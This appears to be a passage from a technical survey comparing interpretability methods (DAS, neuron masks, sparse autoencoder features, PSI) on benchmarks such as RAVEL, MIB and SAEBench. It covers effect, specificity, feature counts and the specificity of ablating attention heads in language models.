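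Multi-task DAS's lead over plain DAS varies by entity type. On new entities, it leads by 11.3 points for cities, 5.3 for Nobel laureates and 4.2 for occupations. The two are level for physical objects, and plain DAS leads by 2.3 points for verbs. The average can hide the fact that neither method separated the past tense of new verbs from their other attributes. Plain DAS changed the past tense 92.0 percent of the time but left the other attributes alone only 11.9 percent of the time, so it was in effect changing the whole verb. Multi-task DAS left the other attributes alone 88.4 percent of the time but changed the past tense only 1.2 percent of the time.

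Some of the failures probably come from the model rather than the methods. None of the five supervised methods separated country from language or latitude from longitude, even though their training objectives differ. Language and continent could be separated. Measured specificity also depends on the layer. For a city's country, the Iso of multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the overall score peaked, so a test only at layer 8 would have made the method look much less specific.

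### SAE features against plain neurons

In RAVEL, a classifier picked the SAE features, and the reconstruction error counted against them. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) replaced the classifier with a learned binary mask. It tested whether features from four public SAEs could be used to change a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse. The SAE features struggled to match a mask over plain neurons, and none of the SAEs came close to DAS.

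Mueller and colleagues ran a similar comparison on larger models in MIB (2025) and also restored the reconstruction error. They scored each method by the percentage of swaps that give the answer the hypothesis predicts. In most tasks, they tested each method on the residual stream at a few hand-picked tokens and kept the best token at each layer. They reported both the mean score over layers and the score at the best layer.

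In MIB's version of RAVEL, half of the questions are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one. A single score therefore covers both effect and specificity, and an edit that does nothing should again score about 50. The training pairs also include questions about another attribute, with the original answer as the target. This makes MIB's "DAS" closer to Huang and colleagues' multi-task version than to the original. The table gives the mean over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

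| Method | Gemma-2: continent | Gemma-2: country | Gemma-2: language | Llama-3.1: continent | Llama-3.1: country | Llama-3.1: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Mask on neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Mask on principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
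| Mask on SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Whole vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

MIB reports scores for both neuron masks and SAE feature masks on 16 combinations of model and variable. Neurons score higher in all 16 when the scores are averaged over layers, by 1 to 14 points. SAE features score higher in three when only the best layer is compared, each time by one point.

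This is the cleanest comparison of units in the benchmark, because both masks train on the same pairs with the same loss and differ only in the coordinates they can select. It covers only particular public SAEs, though, and researchers have since tested newer ones on RAVEL. Restoring the reconstruction error may also limit what the SAE features can do, since a mask over neurons can in principle change any part of the vector.

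### The position of an answer

MIB's multiple-choice task separates the position of the correct option from its letter, which usually go together. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D and the second is correct, so the answer is "B". The source question labels its options K to N and the fourth is correct, so the answer is "N". A swap that moves only the position should make the model answer "D", the fourth label of the base question, while a swap that moves only the letter should make it answer "N".

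| Method | Gemma-2: position | Gemma-2: letter | Llama-3.1: position | Llama-3.1: letter | Qwen-2.5: position | Qwen-2.5: letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 78 (100) | 86 (95) |
| Mask on neurons | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 60 (99) | 46 (94) |
| Mask on principal components | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 54 (100) | 22 (76) |
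| Mask on SAE features | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | – | – |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 49 (99) | 35 (99) |

The best-layer scores for the letter are not very informative. At the last layer of the last token, the model is about to output the letter, so replacing the whole vector there is bound to work. This is the crudest method, yet it therefore scores 100 percent in Gemma-2 and beats DAS. The mean is more informative because methods score higher on it if they can also find the letter earlier, where the vector holds other information too.

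Mueller and colleagues average the position scores over three sets of pairs. In one set only the labels differ, so swapping the position should change nothing. An edit that does nothing therefore scores 100 percent on that set and 0 on the other two, for an average of 33 percent. In Gemma-2, the SAE features' mean of 51 percent is 18 points above that baseline, and the DAS mean is 44 points above it. On grade-school science questions in the same format, DAS also had the highest mean for both variables in both models tested.

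A smaller test uses the outputs of four attention heads in GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", these heads make the model less likely to answer "John". Their outputs encode both that name and its position in the sentence. The score is the mean squared error between the predicted and observed logit difference, so lower is better. Swapping whole heads gave 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. DAS gave 2.20 and 2.08, and a mask on neurons gave 2.22 and 2.35. DAS and the mask, which both intervene on parts of heads, separated the two signals better than swapping whole heads, though DAS was barely better than the mask for position.

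### The carry digit

No method did well at finding the carry in two-digit addition. Mean scores in Gemma-2 ranged from 29 for the whole vector to 33 for the mask on neurons, with DAS at 31. In Llama-3.1, DAS scored 54, the mask on neurons 47, and the mask on SAE features 38. Half of the pairs are random, and in half of those the carry is the same in both problems, so leaving the model unchanged scores about 25.

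The scores above the floor may not reflect a carry. The other half of the pairs differ in the carry but share their tens digits, such as 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. Moving the second problem's carry into the first should give 82. But 82 is also the second problem's own answer, so a subspace that moves the finished tens digit also passes. Mueller and colleagues saw this in Llama-3.1, where DAS seemed to find the carry in the middle layers on pairs of this kind but failed completely on random pairs.

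They suggest that these models may not compute a carry at all, or may store it in a form that no linear subspace captures. The difference between the models probably comes from tokenization, since Llama-3.1 tokenizes a two-digit number as one token and Gemma-2 uses a separate token for each digit.

### Were the sizes matched?

MIB did not match sizes across methods. DAS used 16 dimensions for the answer position and the carry, and 32 for each of the two signals in GPT-2's heads. For RAVEL it used an eighth of the residual stream, or 288 dimensions in Gemma-2 and 512 in Llama-3.1. For the answer letter it used half, because Mueller and colleagues expected a token's identity to take up more dimensions. The masks had no penalty on size, and the paper doesn't report how many neurons, components or features they selected.

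At the answer position, the mismatch probably favours the masks. A mask would have to select 16 neurons or fewer to make as small an edit as DAS, and nothing in its training encourages that. DAS therefore seems to have won with the smaller edit. Measured by fitted parameters, however, the mismatch favours DAS, because its 16 directions take 65,536 parameters in Llama-3.1, whereas a mask on neurons has 4,096.

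For RAVEL and the answer letter, it isn't clear which method made the larger edit. A mask that scored 68 on the continent might be a better choice than 512 learned directions that scored 75 if it selected 100 neurons, but not if it selected 3,000. The published scores don't show how many neurons the mask selected.

### Changes to DAS that raise its score

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited teams to beat MIB's baselines. One team entered the track for causal variables with two extensions of DAS. Arad and colleagues describe the first as a small MLP that mixes the coordinates before the swap, followed by tanh, which maps each number to between −1 and 1. The second uses tanh without the MLP.

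On RAVEL in Llama-3.1, the version without the MLP averaged 84 for the continent, 70 for the country and 72 for the language, which is 9, 12 and 9 points more than DAS. The version with the MLP scored 83, 70 and 72, so adding the MLP didn't help there. It did help a little with the answer position, where that version scored 81 in both Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, compared with 77 and 78 for DAS. On the carry, the version without the MLP scored 53, a point below DAS. This is slight evidence against the carry being present but non-linear, although a single tanh can represent only a few non-linear forms.

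The gain on RAVEL is large, but its source is uncertain. Arad and colleagues state that the MLP is active only during training, so part of the improvement may come from an easier search rather than a richer description of the model. They don't give the number of dimensions, so a difference in size could also contribute. They also warn that a sufficiently expressive featurizer can find variables the model doesn't have, and call for more controls.

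### Training on the model's own answers

DAS needs a correct answer for every swap, which the experimenter usually gets by writing a program that solves the task. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, replace that answer with a measurement. The experimenter writes down only the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. The method, PSI, learns a subspace in three steps:

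1. Run the unedited model on the source prompt and record its probability for each listed answer, divided by their sum. If the model gives 0.70 to the second label and 0.05 to each of the other three, the shares are 0.82 and 0.06 each.
2. Swap the current subspace from the source into the base prompt and record the shares for the base prompt's own labels.
3. Adjust the subspace so that the new shares match the source's, position by position.

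For a question about an attribute that the swap should not affect, the target is the base prompt's original shares. Pairing the prompts at random is enough. The main benchmark runs used correct answers only to remove prompts that the model got wrong.

Muratore and Mathis used the same number of dimensions as MIB's DAS in every test and added a random subspace of that size as a control. The figures are means over layers.

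| Variable | Model | Random subspace | DAS | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: position | Gemma-2 | 33 | 77 | 76 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 33 | 77 | 80 |
| | Qwen-2.5 | 33 | 78 | 75 |
| Multiple choice: letter | Gemma-2 | 19 | 95 | 94 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 16 | 94 | 98 |
| | Qwen-2.5 | 7 | 86 | 92 |
| Science questions: position | Gemma-2 | 33 | 76 | 71 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 33 | 74 | 80 |
| Science questions: letter | Gemma-2 | 18 | 88 | 95 |
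| | Llama-3.1 | 17 | 88 | 97 |
| Carry | Gemma-2 | 26 | 31 | 38 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 26 | 54 | 52 |

The random subspaces confirm the floors of 33 for the position and about 25 for the carry. A subspace's size alone explains little, since even a random subspace covering half of the residual stream moved the letter in at most 19 percent of swaps on average.

PSI beats the published DAS scores in seven of the twelve rows, but it had more data and training steps. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same data and training, the two performed about equally well. On RAVEL, PSI trailed DAS for every model and attribute tested. The quality of PSI's targets depends on the model's own probabilities, which on RAVEL are spread over many possible answers.

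Their analysis of the carry suggests that the benchmark's scoring rule explains part of the failure in Gemma-2. At layer 19, the swap produced the exact predicted answer 46.3 percent of the time. When they compared only the two possible sums, with and without the carry, the model ranked the predicted one higher 71.3 percent of the time. The swap often changed this ranking as intended, but the model then wrote a number that was neither sum, which the benchmark counts as a failure.

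They also tested how far the learned position generalises by training subspaces on one set of labels in Gemma-2, then relabelling the options without retraining. With lowercase letters in both questions, every swap worked. When only the source had digits as labels, 92 to 96 percent of swaps worked. When the base question had digits, only 45 to 49 percent did, although the model answers 95 percent of such questions correctly. DAS and PSI gave similar results. Both methods' subspaces encode the position independently of the source's labels, but the model doesn't rely on them alone in every format.

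Principal components do much worse than DAS on MIB's swaps, but they did slightly better when Muratore and Mathis steered the model instead. They trained a small controller that computes an edit within a given subspace to produce a requested answer, with no source prompt. On the multiple-choice task, 94.8 percent of requests succeeded in a subspace trained jointly with the controller. In fixed subspaces of the same size, 83.9 percent succeeded with principal components, 81.7 percent with DAS and 34.2 percent with a random subspace.

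### Does DAS win because it trains on the test?

DAS's training loss is a smooth version of the score that MIB reports, while SAE training and principal component analysis don't involve swaps. DAS may therefore score highest because of how it is trained. If so, its lead doesn't show that learned subspaces are better units than SAE features. Mueller and colleagues agree that the result is unsurprising and call DAS a "skyline", an upper reference for methods that learn their features without supervision.

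The reply holds for one use of the DAS scores, as a reference for what other methods could find. If 16 learned directions can move the answer position in 93 percent of swaps at Gemma-2's best layer, then such a subspace exists, however DAS found it, and SAE features that reach 65 percent at their own best layer have missed something. But the DAS scores aren't a maximum. Mueller and colleagues didn't tune their baselines exhaustively, and results from both the shared task and PSI have since exceeded their DAS scores.

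The objection is weaker against other comparisons. Masks over neurons and masks over SAE features receive the same supervision, so supervision can't explain why the SAE features score lower. Huang and colleagues' scores on new entities also allow a comparison of neurons and learned directions at equal supervision. DAS scores 4.3 points higher than the neuron mask when both are trained only on counterfactual answers, and 6.4 points higher when both are also trained on answers that should stay the same. The additional training raises the mask's score by only 1.5 points and DAS's by 3.6. On RAVEL, then, the choice of unit mattered more than this extra supervision.

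Muratore and Mathis measured how much the supervision contributes at one layer of Gemma-2. DAS-style training with hand-made pairs and correct answers reached 91.4 percent. Replacing the correct answers with the model's own probabilities lowered this to 89.9, and then shuffling the pairs made almost no difference. Drawing the sources from a less varied set of prompts lowered the score by another 5.6 points, and using random pairs from all 383 available prompts brought it back to 90.8. So the correct answers matter little compared with the variety of prompts. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because every one of these versions still trains on the outcomes of swaps.

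DAS may owe some of its advantage to flexibility, since it fits many more numbers than a mask on neurons and fits them to the model's outputs. Arora and colleagues tested this with arbitrary answers, and in the larger models DAS lost its lead to the probe. RAVEL and MIB have no such control. They do test on new examples, which guards against memorising training pairs but not against finding a direction that changes the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The carry result offers some reassurance, because DAS had the same kind of training there and still failed on random pairs, where a search that could produce any requested answer would have succeeded.

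The scores also cover only concepts that the experimenter already knows to look for. DAS and PSI both need a list of possible answers and a prediction for each swap, so neither can be used to find a concept that nobody has thought of. An SAE can, but none of these benchmarks measures this.

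## How many sparse autoencoder features does it take to match a learned subspace?

No fixed number of SAE features corresponds to one dimension of a learned subspace. Published counts for a single concept range from two features per edit, in SAEs trained on one narrow task, to 12,900 features in a mask learned for the country a city is in. Some of this spread comes from how researchers trained the SAE and chose the features. The rest comes from whether they count every selected feature or only those that change on a given prompt.

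### Why a small subspace can need many features

An SAE feature adds a non-negative multiple of one direction, so even a concept on a single line needs two features if it can vary both ways along that line. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found pairs with opposite directions among "dense" features, which are active on a large share of tokens.

In two dimensions, the number of features needed depends on how sparse the SAE is. Suppose the months of the year lie on a circle in a plane, which a learned subspace covers with two directions. Four SAE features, one for each direction along each axis, can reproduce any point on the circle with at most two active. But SAE training favours fewer active features, and if only one may be active at a time, each covers only a short arc. With n evenly spaced features, the worst error is sin(π/n) times the radius, so keeping the error below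 10 percent of the radius takes 32 features.

This is called feature splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that giving every feature a single direction can cause it. Their alternative SAE gives each dictionary entry a small subspace instead. In GPT-2, at a matched budget, a few coordinates of this SAE predicted the members of a concept family more accurately than a few ordinary SAE features did, but the new SAE reconstructed the activations less well.

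Absorption affects concepts that form a hierarchy. Every prompt about Paris is also about a European city, so an SAE can use one fewer active feature by building "European" into its Paris feature and leaving the general European feature off. Swapping only the general feature then changes nothing on Paris prompts. Adding the Paris feature to the selection restores the effect, but it also changes the city's language and whatever else the feature encodes about Paris.

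Several features may also carry the same information, so removing one does little lasting damage. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) zeroed features that respond to a single word. In the LlamaScope collection, the word's rank returned to within twice its original value 96 to 98 percent of the time. Features from GemmaScope and from a third family, BatchTopK, had no such backup. The activation function didn't explain the difference, so the training recipe is the most likely cause. A feature count from one family of SAEs may therefore not hold for another.

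*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared SAEs of seven sizes at one layer of Gemma-2-2B and found that the number of features with a strong estimated effect on the output grew much more slowly than the dictionary. The largest SAE had 64 times as many features as the smallest and 15.6 times as many that fired with any regularity, but the number whose estimated effect passed a fixed threshold grew only by a factor of 4.35, from 328 to 1,427. That number dipped at 65,536 features. Sarkar and Deka attribute the dip to splitting, which can turn one strong feature into two that each miss the threshold, though they could test this only indirectly.

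Deng, Jin and colleagues hypothesise in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* that activations contain a low-dimensional dense component that the model uses but that no sparse dictionary represents well. The work on dense features offers some support. An SAE trained on activations with the subspace those features span removed learns almost no dense features, so they seem to reflect the model rather than the SAE's training.

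### Distilling a subspace into a few features

The most direct test is causal sparse distillation, introduced in the ICML 2026 workshop paper *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces*. The teacher is a subspace that already works, found by a method like DAS. The student may change only a small number K of features in an existing SAE, and the method picks the K features whose swap best reproduces the teacher's results. The student's score as a share of the teacher's measures how much of the subspace's effect the K features reproduce.

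The paper first checks the method on 16 synthetic cases where the correct features are known. When other features were correlated with the correct ones, distillation with a sparsity penalty still recovered exactly the correct set, while a binary mask and difference in means did not. The large masks in other studies may therefore include features that only correlate with the concept.

The results on Gemma and Qwen models differ by task. On multiple-choice questions, the selected features did better than random sets of the same size. At some sites in models with 27 billion parameters, a small set of features could not match the learned subspace. On RAVEL, random sets recovered about as much as the selected ones, so a high recovery rate there is not evidence that the selection found meaningful features.

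RAVEL's high baseline may be part of the reason. An edit that does nothing scores about 50, so if the teacher scores 75 and the baseline isn't subtracted, that edit "recovers" about two thirds of the teacher's score.

A companion paper, *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*, examines what makes a subspace easy to recover. It uses two statistics that researchers can compute before distillation: how closely the directions of the top K features line up with the teacher's subspace, and the decoder's stable rank, which measures how evenly its directions spread over the available dimensions. Together they predicted recovery in left-out cases with an R² of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Model size alone gave −2.00, much worse than guessing the average. The number of features needed therefore seems to depend mostly on whether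 the dictionary contains directions near the subspace.

### Dictionaries built with labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compare SAEs with a supervised method that has the same form. They use GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John sentences described earlier, which should end in the name that appears only once. Three attributes describe each prompt: the correct name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The output a of an attention head is then roughly

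a ≈ ā + u_correct + u_repeated + u_order

where ā is the average output over all prompts, and each u is the average over prompts with a given attribute value, minus ā. To change the correct name from Mary to Anna, the experimenter subtracts Mary's vector and adds Anna's.

The matching SAE edit removes one feature and adds another. Makelov and colleagues choose the pair that brings the activation closest to its value on a prompt that contains the new name. They then count how often the model predicts the same next word with this edit as it does when they insert that value directly.

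A pair of features could pass this test by overwriting everything. An SAE with one feature for each combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all, could represent any prompt with a single active feature, and swapping it would change all three attributes together. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction each edit removes. With f_i for a feature's activation, d_i for its direction, â for the reconstruction and b for the decoder's constant, a feature's share is

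weight(i) = (f_i d_i)ᵀ(â − b) / ‖â − b‖²

and the shares of all active features sum to 1. A good edit has a high success rate and removes about as much as the supervised edit does.

Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, and allowing them more features per edit helped only slightly. TopK SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionary, and so, to a lesser extent, were gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. SAEs with directions frozen at their random starting values did much worse, so the trained directions mattered.

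Two SAE features can match a supervised edit of the same size, but the conditions favored the SAEs. The competitive SAEs had trained only on sentences of this one type, and the TopK version kept three features active because the task has three attributes. The features worked best when the experimenters chose them separately for each edit, knowing the target activation. Choosing them by how well they matched a name or position was less reliable. Standard SAEs trained on general text did worse still.

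Each edit uses two features, but the whole concept needs more because each name has its own vector. A dictionary that handles 20 names needs at least 20 features. The masks for a city's country also look less extreme when their features are counted per country. If the data covered 158 countries, as Huang and colleagues' did, the TopK mask's 2,828 features come to about 18 per country and the ReLU mask's 12,900 to about 82. Hoang and colleagues found that only 1,167 of the TopK mask's features and 7,715 of the ReLU mask's were active in at least eight contexts.

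### Why nine features can matter more than fifteen

Two ablation experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, removing nine features nearly destroyed a model's ability to do a task, while in the other, removing fifteen barely affected it.

The first is by Hoang and colleagues, who used Gemma-2-2B and four tasks that depend on the prompt:

- Sequence copying: find an earlier occurrence of a random string of words and repeat what followed it.
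- Word Content: learn from examples which label goes with which trigger words, and then label a new list.
- Rule completion: apply rules about made-up categories.
- Translation: follow the pattern of a few translated words.

They looked for features active at the last token on at least 90 percent of examples, and required nearly the same consistency within most groups of related prompts. They then set these features to zero and added the reconstruction error back. As a control, they did the same with 20 random sets of other features, each matched in number and similar in activation frequency and strength. The model answered every test prompt correctly before the ablation. The table gives the number of features removed and the accuracy afterwards, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

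| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence copying | 5: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4: 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word Content | 25: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14: 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Rule completion | 78: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20: 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 27: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16: 66.0% (97.5%) |

In the second experiment, from *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 features on activations from 2,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John type. For each of the 16 names, at least one feature was strongly active when the name was the right answer and only weakly active when it was the repeated name. Removing the fifteen most selective features left GPT-2 small correct on 98.4 percent of prompts and reduced its average margin (the correct name's logit minus the other name's) only from 3.71 to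 3.33.

Comparing nine features with fifteen is misleading because most of the fifteen do nothing on any given prompt. Removing a name feature lowered the margin by 0.67 on average on prompts where that name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Removing all fifteen therefore takes away only one or two relevant features per prompt, too few to overcome a margin of 3.7. Hoang and colleagues' nine features are active on nearly every prompt, so removing them usually takes away nine active features.

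The scoring differs too. Munigety counts an answer as correct if the model prefers the right name to the other name in the sentence, so a model that guessed would get half of the prompts right. Hoang and colleagues' tasks require one particular word, so an ablation can make the model fail by promoting any other word.

The type of SAE probably contributes. Munigety's is a standard SAE with about 87 features active at a time, and the fifteen name features account for only 31 percent of the variation in the activations. Other features may well carry the name too. In Hoang and colleagues' table, the standard ReLU SAE has the weakest effect in every task, although its feature sets are at least as large as the others'.

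The models may differ in redundancy. GPT-2 small has backup attention heads for this task, and the last layers can copy the name again from its original position in the sentence, which an ablation at the final token does not change.

The nine features for Word Content have a large effect, but they aren't specific to it. In the TopK SAE, four of them are also among the five features for sequence copying, an overlap of 0.40 when measured as shared features divided by all features in either set. Removing the nine features therefore probably disrupts several kinds of in-context task. The name features, by contrast, have a small effect that is almost entirely confined to one name.

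That confinement has limits. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the name features stayed nearly as active as before, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For names outside the SAE's training data, other features played that role.

### Do selection scores find the features that matter?

Selecting features poorly can make a concept seem to need more of them than it does. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked features with FDFI, a measure of feature importance that allows for dependence between features. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. They chose this case afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often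 such reversals happen.

They systematically tested how often each score ranked the most influential candidate first, measuring influence by the effect of steering with each candidate at its highest observed activation. Over 28 comparisons in four models, attribution, the gradient-based estimate described earlier, did so 16 times, FDFI 3 times, and the size of the probe's coefficient once. Attribution's advantage was smaller for sets of up to ten features. The sets it chose had larger average ablation effects than FDFI's in three of the models, but smaller ones in Gemma-2-2B.

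Selectivity may be no better at predicting how much a feature's removal matters. Among Munigety's ten most selective name features, the correlation between selectivity and the effect of ablation was −0.56. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when the name was the answer as when it was the repeated name, yet removing it caused a loss of only 0.34 logits. The ratio for "Jane" was only 19, but removing that feature caused a loss of 1.16 logits. With ten features, though, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time, so the evidence for a negative relationship is weak.

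Researchers can also select the feature whose direction is closest to a known direction for the concept. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested this in a toy network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal counted a network feature as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with that of some SAE feature. In a badly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matches were inert, meaning that the matched SAE feature never fired when the network's feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE. Some inert matches had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

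The matches fail because the decoder sets a feature's direction but the encoder determines when it fires. In a TopK SAE, a feature with the right direction can repeatedly miss the top k activations and stay inactive, which happened mostly in the badly trained SAE. The second cause also affects well-trained SAEs. A network short of dimensions may store two features as opposite directions on one line. An SAE feature on that line matches both if the sign is ignored, but fires for only one. Ablating it on prompts that contain the other network feature does nothing, while subtracting its direction still steers the network precisely. The same SAE feature can therefore score zero on an ablation test and very well on a steering test.

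On a public SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal looked for 83 concepts and found matches for seven, one of which was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often a matched feature is inert. A handful of features were nearest to dozens of unrelated concepts, which suggests that nearest-direction searches often return the same few features whatever the concept.

### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, includes two that bear on effect and specificity. Targeted probe perturbation starts with one probe for each class in a category, such as each profession in a set of biographies. For "nurse", the test finds the N features whose removal most damages the nurse probe, sets them to zero, and compares the damage with that to the other probes:

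score = (accuracy lost by the intended probe) − (average accuracy lost by the others)

averaged over classes. If the nurse probe loses 30 points and the others lose 5 on average, nurse contributes 0.25. The test repeats this for values of N from 2 to 500, so it produces a curve of specificity against the number of features, which is close to what a comparison on a feature budget needs. But it measures the effect on probes and not on the model's own answers.

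Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the scores are not very reliable. Five runs on one SAE with different random seeds gave an average of 0.094 at N = 50. Two single runs would need to differ by 0.083, almost as much as that average, for the difference to be reliable. At N = 500, the score fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data made from known features. At N = 10, the score had a correlation of −0.03 with how well an SAE had learned the true directions. A related test, which removes a misleading association from a biased probe, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin advises against using either test.

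The second relevant test is a version of RAVEL that learns a binary mask over SAE features, as Chaudhary and Geiger did on GPT-2, and averages the Cause and Iso scores. It is much more stable, with five runs on a GemmaScope SAE giving a mean of 0.706 and a standard deviation of 0.001. But the Cause score alone had a standard deviation of 0.019, so Iso must have moved almost equally far in the opposite direction to keep the average steady. Each run seems to reach a different trade-off between effect and specificity, which the average doesn't show. Nobody can check this test against known features the way Chanin checked the others, because synthetic activations contain no facts about cities.

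Newer SAEs score higher on it. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proposes BeFOND, a model that has no encoder and instead infers the active features through repeated updates, in which overlapping features suppress one another. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of about 524,000 features.

| SAE | Training tokens | Cause | Iso | Average |
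|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.827 |
| GemmaScope | 8 billion | – | – | 0.756 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.719 | 0.776 | 0.748 |

BeFOND improves on BatchTopK in both effect and specificity, so some of the weakness of SAE features in earlier tests probably came from how the SAEs learned and detected features.

These scores aren't comparable with the original RAVEL results, where SAE features scored 48.6 and multi-task DAS 60.1 out of 100, so they don't show that SAEs have overtaken learned subspaces. The models differ, and the original SAE had only a thirty-second as many features as those in the table. SAEBench's mask is also trained on the outcomes of swaps, as DAS is, unlike the classifier in the original. In MIB, where both methods had the same training pairs, DAS still outperformed SAEs, though the comparison included only older SAEs. Vafaii and colleagues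 compare SAEs with one another and include no learned subspace.

The masks with thousands of features come from this same SAEBench test, so a high score can't show that a few features are enough. A high score may not even require trained features, since Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which baselines with random features matched trained SAEs at causal editing. Makelov and colleagues found the opposite with frozen random directions, but they allowed only two features per edit. Random directions are much more likely to suffice when a mask can combine thousands of them.

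## Is ablating attention heads less specific than editing smaller units?

One attention head in Llama2-7B can write to 128 dimensions of the residual stream, and many heads serve more than one function. Ablating a head removes all of them, so it should be less specific than editing only the part that carries one function. Most of the evidence supports this, but the most direct test ablated heads together with whole MLP blocks, and results for heads depend heavily on what replaces their output.

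### Two signals in the same heads

Four heads in GPT-2 small carry both the name and the position of the subject in the sentences about Mary and John. Mueller and colleagues swapped different combinations of these heads and found that three together best matched the position and the fourth best matched the name. Subspaces that DAS learned within the four heads gave lower errors for both signals than whole heads did. The subspaces were also smaller, with 32 dimensions per signal, compared with 192 for the three position heads together.

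The size of the errors needs some care. The benchmark predicts the logit of the correct name minus that of the subject as

0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × name

where each signal is 1 normally and −1 if the swap reverses it. If the position should flip, an edit that does nothing is off by 4.0 logits, or 16 when squared. If the name should flip, it is off by only 1.5, or 2.4 when squared. The whole-head error of 2.45 for the position is therefore a clear success. The error of 2.82 for the name may be no better than leaving the model alone, and MIB gives no baseline for that. So whole heads isolate the stronger signal well, but it is uncertain whether they isolate the weaker one at all.

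### Damage to other tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether removing one task's circuit harms other tasks. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John sentences, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit by attribution. A task's circuit consisted of the units that scored in the top 10 percent on at least half of its prompts. They set the circuit's units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

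Let Δ(A, B) be the accuracy that task A loses when the experimenter ablates B's circuit. The specificity gap is

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks B

If ablating addition's own circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points. The formula compares the effects of six edits on one task rather than the effects of one edit on six tasks. The two comparisons give the same average over all six tasks because they contain the same terms.

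The table gives the average gap in percentage points for two attribution methods. One averages gradients between two prompts, and the other, RelP, uses a single gradient from a linearised version of the model.

| Units ablated | Averaged gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

When circuits were made of whole components, ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were far more specific. Li and Subramani also tested SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. The difference in damage between ablating a task's own circuit and another task's was 28.3 percent of the original accuracy for SAE features and 29.7 percent for neurons. As in MIB's swaps, SAE features offered no advantage over neurons.

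However, the circuits differed greatly in size. With averaged gradients, the median component circuit covered 88.6 percent of a typical prompt's top tenth, so it contained at least 8.9 percent of all components. The median neuron circuit covered 3.9 percent. Since each of its neurons had to be in the top tenth on at least half of the prompts, it contained at most about 0.8 percent of all neurons. Some of the difference in specificity could therefore come from the size of the edit. For most tasks, the component circuits did more damage than random sets with the same number and types of components, so size alone doesn't explain the damage. But that comparison doesn't test whether a smaller set would have been more specific.

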